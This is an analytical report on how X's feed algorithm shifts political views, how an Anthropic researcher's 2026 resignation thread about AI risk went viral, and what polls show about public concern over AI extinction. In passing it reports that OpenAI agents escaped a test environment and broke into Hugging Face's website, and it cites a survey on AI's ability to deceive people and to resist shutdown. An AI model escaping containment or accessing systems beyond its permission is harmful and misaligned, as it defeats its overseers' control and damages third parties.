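In the table, every effect of switching the algorithm on is statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Testing many outcomes makes a chance finding more likely, so the researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into a single index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved it by about 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off experiment had about three times as many participants, so its null result isn't simply due to a small sample.

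Party loyalty did not change in either experiment. Turning on the algorithm changed the combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation by less than 0.01 standard deviations. Over seven weeks, people could come to think worse of Zelensky or rank immigration higher without feeling more Republican or colder towards Democrats.

Most of the change came from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly shifted, although the groups are too small to be sure of the difference. Democrats were 46% of the participants and Republicans 21%. The algorithm seems to have persuaded mainly people who were already open to conservative messages.

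### What the algorithm showed, and whom people followed

The researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of the two feeds. A language model then labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Posts from or containing | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative views | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal views | 32.0% | 33.0% |
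| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm increased the share of conservative content only modestly, by about 2.5 points, but it changed the kinds of account people saw much more. It more than halved the share of posts from news organisations and showed more from activists and entertainers. It also favoured posts that were already popular, with an average of 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed against 2,781 in the chronological feed.

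The researchers also had permission to see which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on were more likely than those who didn't to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts people followed, so they did not drop the ones they had.

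Gauthier and colleagues propose that the results are lopsided because people who turn off the algorithm still follow the accounts they found through it. Suppose Dana switches from the Following tab to For You, and the algorithm shows her a post by an activist she has never heard of. She likes it and follows the account. If she later goes back to Following, the algorithm no longer introduces her to new accounts, but she still sees the activist's posts.

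The researchers checked part of this by comparing people's chronological feeds after seven weeks. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who did not switch. This difference did not exist before the experiment.

### Does this explain Meta's null results?

If the proposed mechanism is right, it may explain why switching to a chronological feed changed so little on Facebook and Instagram. Most participants had presumably spent years with a ranked feed before Guess and colleagues switched it off, and they kept the friends, pages and groups they had gathered in that time. These experiments are comparable to the half of the X study that switched the ranked feed off, which detected no effect either. Neither Meta experiment tested switching a ranked feed on.

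Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely are consistent with the same explanation, because leaving cuts them off from its accounts as well as its algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 experiment found that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In the 2020 project, deactivating Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

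The account fits the like-minded experiment less well. Nyhan's team didn't change people's friends or pages but demoted posts from those on their own side, so participants saw about a third less from sources the algorithm might have helped them find. If those sources were sustaining people's views, the reduction should have had some effect. Perhaps 92 like-minded posts a day were still enough to sustain their views, or perhaps Facebook friendships, which often begin offline, depend less on the algorithm than follows on X do.

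About half of the posts that Gauthier's participants saw on X were political, compared with 13.5% of what participants in the chronological experiment saw on Facebook. The comparison is rough because the two teams classified posts differently, but changing how posts are ranked is less likely to affect political views when few of the posts are political.

The X study's evidence also has gaps. The switch-on result is based on about 1,200 people, and the result about whom they followed is based on only 556 of them. Roughly 85% of all participants said they stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension found 89% compliance among those who ran it. Some people didn't stick to their assigned feed, which would tend to make the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

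People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news than other users. The researchers reweighted the data so that the two starting groups matched on such traits, and the results held. But reweighting cannot correct for traits nobody measured. People who choose to avoid an algorithm might react to one more strongly, and the lopsided results would then partly reflect who was in each group.

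No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow and the evidence that people keep the accounts they follow come from different sets of users, so Dana's whole story is a reasonable inference from two separate findings.

The experiment took place in 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter but about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump, and X has since rewritten its ranking software. The conservative tilt may by now have grown, shrunk or disappeared. The way the algorithm introduces people to new accounts is probably more lasting than the tilt, because any feed that recommends accounts people don't follow can do it.

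### What might carry over to AI risk

Everything in this part is inference, because these experiments asked about elections, parties, policies and a war, and never about AI.

The most useful idea for AI risk is that a feed can introduce people to sources they keep following. A football fan who sees one alarming clip about AI will probably forget it. If he follows the creator, he may see dozens of posts about AI over the next year, even if X changes its ranking. New followers would then be a better sign of lasting reach than views. By that measure, Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clip, which gained about 11,000 followers from 1.4 million views, would have had a small lasting effect.

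The accounts people follow may matter even more for AI risk than for party politics, because most feeds contain so little about AI risk. Reordering a feed in which one post in 1,000 concerns AI would add or remove only a handful of posts a month. A person who follows two or three accounts devoted to the subject would see far more than that.

Views on AI risk may also be easier to change than party loyalty. People on X changed their opinions of Zelensky and of the Trump investigations while their partisanship stayed the same, and a single video affected moderates on the imitation YouTube. Most people have had much less time to form a view about losing control of AI than about Democrats and Republicans. The shift in policy priorities is perhaps the closest parallel, since AI safety campaigners often have difficulty getting people to see the issue as a priority.

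The same evidence also gives reasons to expect smaller effects. Watching slanted videos about gun control and the minimum wage for 23 minutes barely changed people's views. Many Americans have long-settled opinions on both subjects, but it is at best a guess that views about AI would change more. On X, the people whose views changed were mostly those whose political leaning matched the message. Nobody knows who is similarly predisposed to accept claims about existential risk, and those people may not divide along party lines.

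Piccardi's experiment is harder to apply to AI because it measured hostility between two groups that already disliked each other, and the argument about AI does not yet divide the public that way. Its finding about mood is easier to apply. If a week of hostile political posts made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, a run of posts predicting human extinction might well do the same, and the feeling might pass just as quickly without changing what they believe.

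The effect could also work against the campaigners. The accounts that gained followers in 2023 belonged to activists, and the algorithm showed far fewer posts from news organisations. A user who discovers the subject of AI through X might therefore follow a campaigner for a pause, an enthusiast for faster development or an influencer paid to praise American AI, and would be less likely to see news coverage of the dispute between them.

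## How did one resignation post about AI risk spread in September 2026?

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in a seven-post thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The first post passed 170 million views in about a week. Earlier resignation posts with much the same warning about AI risk had drawn about six million views at most, and people have argued about why this one did so much better. Some credit its message and timing, while others think professional campaigners staged the whole event.

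### What Coxon wrote

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which developers train it on huge amounts of text, images and code. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. In the first post he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Most headlines used a line from later in the thread, where he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

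paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post that takes Coxon's side, goes through the rest of the thread. Coxon wrote that executives tone down their fears for the press but express them in private, and that Anthropic is determined to get there first because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly. He thought the remedy might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

None of this revealed a company secret. Mint reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about the corners companies would cut as the pressure grew. In *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted by Hindustan Times, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he was only saying in public what AI researchers say to one another.

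### The first day

The most detailed timeline comes from a critic, amuse on X, in *Follow the Power*. Coxon posted at 8:04 p.m. Eastern time on 8 September, though some outlets give the date as 9 September because it was already that day in Europe. Within 15 minutes, three people who work for AI safety groups had quoted the post to their own followers. They were Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for state AI laws; Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo has about 50,000 followers on X, according to *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* ("Now everyone knows him"), a profile in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung.

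At 9:27 p.m., 83 minutes after the thread began, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% and acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. By about 3:30 a.m., Stanciuc (2026) had reported both the resignation and Hubinger's reply in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

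Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also backed the account, as did Joe Benton, who called it "broadly accurate". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher. According to the Wall Street Journal profile, however, Benton had left Anthropic in late August for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and had been on Coxon's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubinger and Marks, by contrast, still worked at Anthropic when they contradicted the company.

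The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on the resignation at about the same time as the thread. The next day Coxon gave several interviews, including one to Bret Baier of Fox News. Senator Bernie Sanders cited him that morning, within 15 hours of the thread, and Illinois governor JB Pritzker cited him 42 minutes later. The resignation was useful to Sanders because he and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence five days before it. Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an analysis for public relations staff.

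The post also reached people with no role in AI policy. *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* ("Resignation of Anthropic researcher Coxon causes a stir"), by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, lists reactions on 9 September from the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the commentators Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

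### Company heads join in

Anthropic was slow to respond. *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the company defended its safety record on 10 September, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. That day Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

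On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers should slow the pace of improvement in the most advanced models and let outside evaluators into their laboratories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft expressed support. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As paddo points out, Amodei and Coxon agree about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

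Others rejected the warning. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but found predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a broad slowdown. Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax, and China accused the American executives of fearmongering.

### Counting the views

Coxon's views came quickly, and outlets reported very different totals for the first day or two.

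| When | Views of the first post | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, 8–9 September | nearly 76 million | Deadline, cited by ContentGrip |
| First 24 hours | over 90 million | Kleine Zeitung |
| First 24 hours | over 123 million | amuse on X |
| About 10 September | over 115 million | Axios, cited by ContentGrip |
| About 10 September | over 125 million | Mint |
| 13 September | 169 million | paddo |
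| 16 September | 171 million | Kleine Zeitung |
| 25 September | 173 million | Model Republic |

The early figures probably differ because people read the counter at different times. It was rising by several million an hour, so two readings six hours apart could differ by 25 million, and "the next day" could mean any time from morning to midnight. The later figures are consistent with one another. By 13 September the post had about 98% of the views it would have on 25 September. This slowdown is consistent with the feed no longer showing old posts, though people may also have moved on to Amodei's essay.

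Kleine Zeitung mistakenly writes that the message reached 171 million people. That number is X's view count, which includes repeat viewings by the same person. It also covers only the first post, which contained an accusation of recklessness but not the sentence about everyone dying by the end of the decade.

On 13 September the post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030. By 16 September Coxon had nearly 300,000 followers, about one for every 570 views. The post gained followers at a lower rate than Michaël Trazzi's most popular TikTok clip, but far more in total. Those followers will see Coxon's later posts, but there may be few of them, since he followed only 22 accounts and had hardly used the site before.

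### The case for orchestration

Sceptics argued that an account with almost no followers or earlier posts doesn't reach a huge audience in a day by itself, that three organised groups with a common funder spread the message at once, and that the Wall Street Journal must have known about it in advance. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, set out most of this case on X on 9 September, and Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) repeated it the next day. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, took it to a larger audience on the All-In podcast. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) ("Coxon, AI whistleblower?") gives the passage in French. Musk, who owns X, said he could not recall a new and nearly inactive account spreading a message this way. He also endorsed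 slowing down, so he questioned the spread more than the danger.

The common funder is Jaan Tallinn, who also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. According to an article by the X account amuse, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025. The third grant listed, $1.6 million, was for the AI Policy Institute. Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, and the article doesn't explain the connection between the two organizations. The account concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

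On 24 September the technology and politics site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with the institute he founded. The evidence for the various claims is very uneven.

| Claim | What it depends on | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The account was almost unused | The public profile | Documented, though the suggestion that Coxon had deleted older posts is a guess |
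| Staff of three safety groups shared the post within 15 minutes | Public posts with times | Documented |
| About ten people agreed to help spread it | Coxon's own statements | Coxon acknowledges it |
| The Journal had the story in advance | An exclusive that quoted Coxon and ran alongside the thread | Very likely |
| The Journal's story appeared 18 minutes before the thread | Someone who saw the page at the time | Nobody can now check, because the Journal has updated the page |
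| DEY. tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September | An email that Pirate Wires obtained, plus two unnamed sources | Reported, and neither Coxon nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires |
| DEY. booked other interviews in advance to coincide with the post | One unnamed source | Reported, with no published document |
| Coxon joined Anthropic intending to resign like this | Sacks's suggestion | No evidence |

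The French magazine L'ADN makes the point about the Journal's page and adds that no independent inquiry has found a psychological operation. Its article also shows how details change as such a story spreads. It lists Tallinn among the people who first shared the post, but in Sacks's account Tallinn funded them.

The 18 minutes received more attention than they deserved. Reporters often get a story early if they agree to hold it until a set time, and anyone with a serious announcement might arrange this. Such an arrangement would show that Coxon planned the announcement, which he has never denied.

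### Was it sincere?

Nothing in the record suggests that Coxon doesn't believe what he wrote. He first came across the idea that AI could threaten human survival at school, in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owns OpenAI shares. A warning that led governments to restrain OpenAI would be unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

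Sceptics point to a scholarship of about $20,000 that Coxon received in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to AI safety work and an investor in Anthropic. They also point to his time at Newspeak House, a London residence for people interested in technology and politics. Even amuse on X accepts that both facts fit either story. In the Wall Street Journal profile, a friend remembers trying and failing to persuade Coxon to give up pretraining because it was dangerous, and a former colleague calls him a "normal researcher". These accounts sound more like someone who changed his mind slowly than an undercover activist.

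The argument over how long Coxon worked at Anthropic adds little. Critics said six weeks or two months, and one of them based the estimate on a conference photograph from July. Coxon told Axios he had worked there for four months, which fits the Washington Post's report that he arrived in May.

Coxon's sincerity also doesn't make him right. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, compared asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he is a good source on how fast they improve and what his colleagues say informally. He is a weaker authority on whether researchers can control the models. Hubinger does work on that question, but was giving a personal estimate.

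### Was it assisted?

Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. He told CNN that he wrote the thread beforehand and revised it several times with a friend, hoping it would go slightly viral. He told the Washington Post about a group chat of roughly ten people who would help spread it. If Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo were in that chat, that would explain their quick reactions, but no one has published the list of members.

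When Baier asked him whether he had worked with third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", he answered, "Not at all." He gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. The conservative site RedState argues that the email from DEY. disproves the first denial, because the firm was trying to book him on the day he made it.

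The email doesn't contradict what he told the Washington Post, because it is dated 9 September, after the thread. Two unnamed people told Pirate Wires that the firm was actively working with him. If they are correct, his other statement, "not at all", was untrue, at least if "coming out" includes the interviews. He might have thought of the ten people he had just asked for help as friends rather than third parties, but viewers would reasonably have understood that he had acted alone.

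Pirate Wires made a further claim that would be more serious if true. Its announcement on X, copied to a conservative forum in SmokingJoe's *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), cited a source with direct knowledge who said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for interviews that overlapped with the resignation. That would mean the firm knew of the plan beforehand. But the claim rests on one unnamed person, and Coxon could have told Soares or the firm without either of them running the campaign. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the report does not show that anyone invented the warnings.

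### Could assistance alone explain the scale?

Rough arithmetic suggests that the helpers' own followers could account for only a small share of the views. If ten helpers each had 50,000 followers, as Kokotajlo does, with no overlap, and every follower saw the post twice, that would come to a million views, or about 0.6% of the total. The rest would have had to come from other people sharing the post and from X continuing to show it to strangers.

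Press and television coverage could not have produced the first wave of views either. The post drew nearly 76 million views overnight, before the Fox interview and before Sanders or Pritzker mentioned it. Any work DEY. did to book interviews on 9 September came after the post had already spread widely. The Journal's article may have given early readers a reason to take an unknown account seriously, but nobody has published figures for how many people came to the post from it. The interviews mattered more for reaching people who don't use X.

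Earlier resignation posts also suggest that support from AI safety groups wasn't enough to produce 170 million views. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first 48 hours. Both had worked on safety and were better placed than Coxon to judge it. Much the same network of safety groups existed both times and had good reason to share their posts. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has traced who shared the earlier posts first, and X changed its feed between 2024 and 2026.

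The network may still have been necessary. Coxon's account was so small that his post probably qualified for X's trial of new posts by small accounts, which ends after a limited number of views. Without shares from people whose followers care about AI, the post might then have stopped spreading. Once it had an audience, the feed could have spread it further, because X's formula favours replies and copied links over likes, and an insider's accusation in plain English is easy to argue with and to send to a relative. Alberto writes in the AI newsletter *The Singularity Paradox* that family members and friends with no technical background had got in touch about the post. This account of the feed is an inference from the published formula, since X has not released its predictions for this post.

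Coxon stood out, in paddo's view, because current employees publicly agreed with him. Leike's and Sharma's colleagues had mostly stayed quiet. Hubinger's reply at 9:27 came early enough to affect nearly all of the spread, and it turned one person's claim into something closer to a confirmation. Amodei's agreement came too late to affect the view count, because the post had 169 million views on the morning paddo wrote about it. Agreement from other insiders probably helped the post spread more than Coxon's own insider status did.

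The timing may matter just as much. Garfinkle quotes Fortune colleagues who point to growing anxiety about data centres and jobs, and to a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's website. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways to deliberately pace AI development. Nobody can separate the effect of the incident from that of Hubinger's reply, because both were present in this single case.

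X already holds data that could narrow this down in ways a list of the group chat's members could not. Hourly views, split by source into followers, strangers' feeds, searches and outside links, would show when the post stopped depending on the network. A record of who saw it through whom would show how many views traced back to the first ten shares. X could also count the separate accounts behind the 173 million views, estimate how many were automated and say whether its staff had manually boosted or limited the post.

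Outsiders could, without X's cooperation, collect other posts by small accounts that Calvin, Wildeford or Kokotajlo shared within 15 minutes and count how many reached a million views. If almost none did, early help from this network would look like a minor cause.

### The backlash

The attacks on Coxon soon spread to the people around him. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. Johnston sorts the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a while, but they rose sharply after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

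Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the super PAC Leading the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and Innovation Council Action, whose adviser wrote articles that some paid influencers had shared. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left who regard fears about AI safety as industry hype. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) similarly describes a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic.

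The article appeared in Model Republic, which Johnston's own advocacy group publishes, so the accuser is again an interested party. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk to the public and that they deserve scepticism too. A more basic problem is that Johnston chose the accounts because they were pushing the attacks, so the data show who the loudest critics were but not what share of all criticism they produced. Many critics would have reacted to the biggest AI story of the year on the same day without anybody organising them.

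Johnston's evidence for coordination is shared funders and quick timing. Sacks used much the same evidence against Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo, and it proves little in either case about who planned what. The evidence of help with the resignation itself is stronger, because Coxon has described the group chat and Pirate Wires has the email. Pirate Wires may have been glad to embarrass the safety movement, but its email is the best available document on how the interviews came about.

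## How many people have heard of AI risk, and what have they taken in?

X's counter shows that Jacob Coxon's post appeared on screens about 173 million times, but only surveys can show how many people heard the warning. The closest measure is a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and stronger safety standards. People could truthfully say this after reading about Dario Amodei's essay, without having heard of Coxon or the risk of human extinction. Some probably also overstated how closely they had followed the news.

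Awareness of AI in general is a little higher. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and that 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month. It asked its main questions of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Someone who has heard a lot about AI may still not have heard about its risks, only about topics such as homework and share prices.

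Fewer people know the facts behind the warning. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) tested Americans' knowledge of AI, just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to prevent a shutdown. Both abilities are central to the argument that developers could lose control. Half of those surveyed also thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards, so belief in the danger doesn't depend on knowing how it might arise. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and decided which answers were correct, so a neutral organization might have produced different scores.

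Pollsters do not seem to have asked people where they heard about AI risk. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether people had followed the news, and the Annenberg center asked how much they had heard. Without that question, nobody can say how many of the 69% learned of the warnings from a feed, a television bulletin or a relative. It isn't hard to write, since the EA Survey has long asked respondents where they first heard of effective altruism.

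### What Americans told pollsters in September

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of the resignation. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points.

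*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, held from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, 73% of Americans expressed concern about human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, which is the specialists' main fear.

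### Why the percentages cannot be subtracted

Many Americans already held such views before the resignation. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, cites an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity and 63% expected it to become too advanced for humans to control. The post also cites the 63% from Politico's poll and concludes that belief "rose on cue" in September 2026. The two polls used different questions, so the ten-point difference between 53% and Politico's 63% can't be credited to Coxon and his colleagues.

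In a poll from between the two dates, 27% of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | When | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely AI is to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
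| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will one day destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Differences in wording explain the table much better than a change in opinion, which would mean that belief halved in eight months and then more than doubled in three. Someone who puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at about 10% might well tell Politico that the risk is significant and tell Yahoo that the event is not very likely, and neither answer would be a mistake.

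"Concern" is even less precise, because it depends on both how likely people think an event is and how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, since everyone would die. On 10 September YouGov asked Britons another version, whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", which makes people use one of two words for any probability from one in a thousand to near certainty.

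Poll results depend on the answer options as well as the question. Politico offered two options, and 48% chose to pause the development of more advanced AI while 31% chose to continue it. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many who chose the pause in Politico's poll might have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

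### What changed after the resignation?

Repeating a question in the same words gives better evidence of change. Since March 2026, Reuters and Ipsos have asked whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. The share who said "negative" rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far, while 11% said "positive".

Sampling error alone could produce a rise of three points. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and the August sample was presumably of similar size, since Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,271 people in May, with a margin of 2.8. Both polls contain chance error, so the margin for the difference between them is larger than for either one:

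margin for the change = √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Each poll would need roughly twice as many people to distinguish a three-point change from chance. Changes within a party are even harder to detect. In May the margin of error was 5 points for Republicans and 5.5 for Democrats, so a party's result would have to move by about 7 points between two such polls for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

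Quinnipiac also repeated a question about AI's effect on people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March. In both series, general opinion of AI moved slightly at most. But neither included a question about extinction, and people could have become more worried about extinction without thinking worse of AI's effect on their own lives.

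Over a longer period, though with long gaps, YouGov has asked in the same words how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, and 43% of 1,989 in November that year. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used nearly identical wording. So concern was, if anything, falling while ChatGPT became a familiar product.

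It has since risen again among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Because the two surveys were three years apart, we can't tell how much of the 19-point rise among liberals came from September's news.

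Wariness of AI in general was also growing well before September. SmarterArticles cites Pew's finding that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by the middle of 2026. Research!America, which promotes medical research, has asked people since 2020 to choose between a statement about AI's potential and one about its risks, such as job loss and data abuse. The share who chose the risks rose from about 33% to 49%. The resignation post came during this gradual shift of about three points a year on either measure. A real three-point rise in a single month would be far faster, but the Reuters and Ipsos polls are too small to show whether the rise was real.

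Better measurements are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys on AI give only a snapshot, which makes it hard to follow changes over time. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and plans to repeat the survey regularly. Sampling error would hardly matter with samples that large, but a year's events would separate the two rounds, and the company running the survey is the one Coxon left.

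### Believing without prioritising

In the poll that Jain reports, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named it. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who named AI therefore did not think extinction likely.

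Jain's headline that people "don't care" overstates this result, because respondents could name only two issues. Someone who named the cost of living and healthcare might have put AI third. The poll also predates the resignation, so AI may have moved up the list since.

Other surveys that let people rate several worries show the same gap. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on personal privacy, and 76% about government surveillance. In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In June, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work (Reuters, 2026, *Half of Americans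 fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*).

The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, which fits these results. The finding is hard to judge from The Philadelphia Inquirer's coverage, which omits the number of people surveyed and their countries. It is a little more credible because the foundation works on AI safety and might have preferred a different result.

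Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries doesn't show how much people worry about AI, because AI was not among the 16 worries respondents could choose from. The blog SmarterArticles nevertheless treats the survey as proof that AI hardly registers. Its other example is better evidence. About 300 people joined a march past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever organised on AI safety.

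LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September poll by Opinium, taken after the resignation, in which almost one in four British adults said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. People often misjudge their own habits, and a question that mentions alarming warnings encourages them to say they reacted. By October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that about half of Britons still used AI every week and that their concerns centred on privacy and trust.

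### Who worries more?

Party differences among Americans depend heavily on the question asked. Blaze Media stressed how closely the two sides agreed in Politico's poll, where 17% of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters thought destruction almost certain. But adding up the poll's three levels of risk gives 61% of Trump's voters and 72% of Harris's. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, reports a much larger gap on how serious the risks are.

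| What people said | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, September 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% | 61% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Pause the development of more advanced AI | 58% | 44% |
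| Extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment | about two-thirds | about 4 in 10 |

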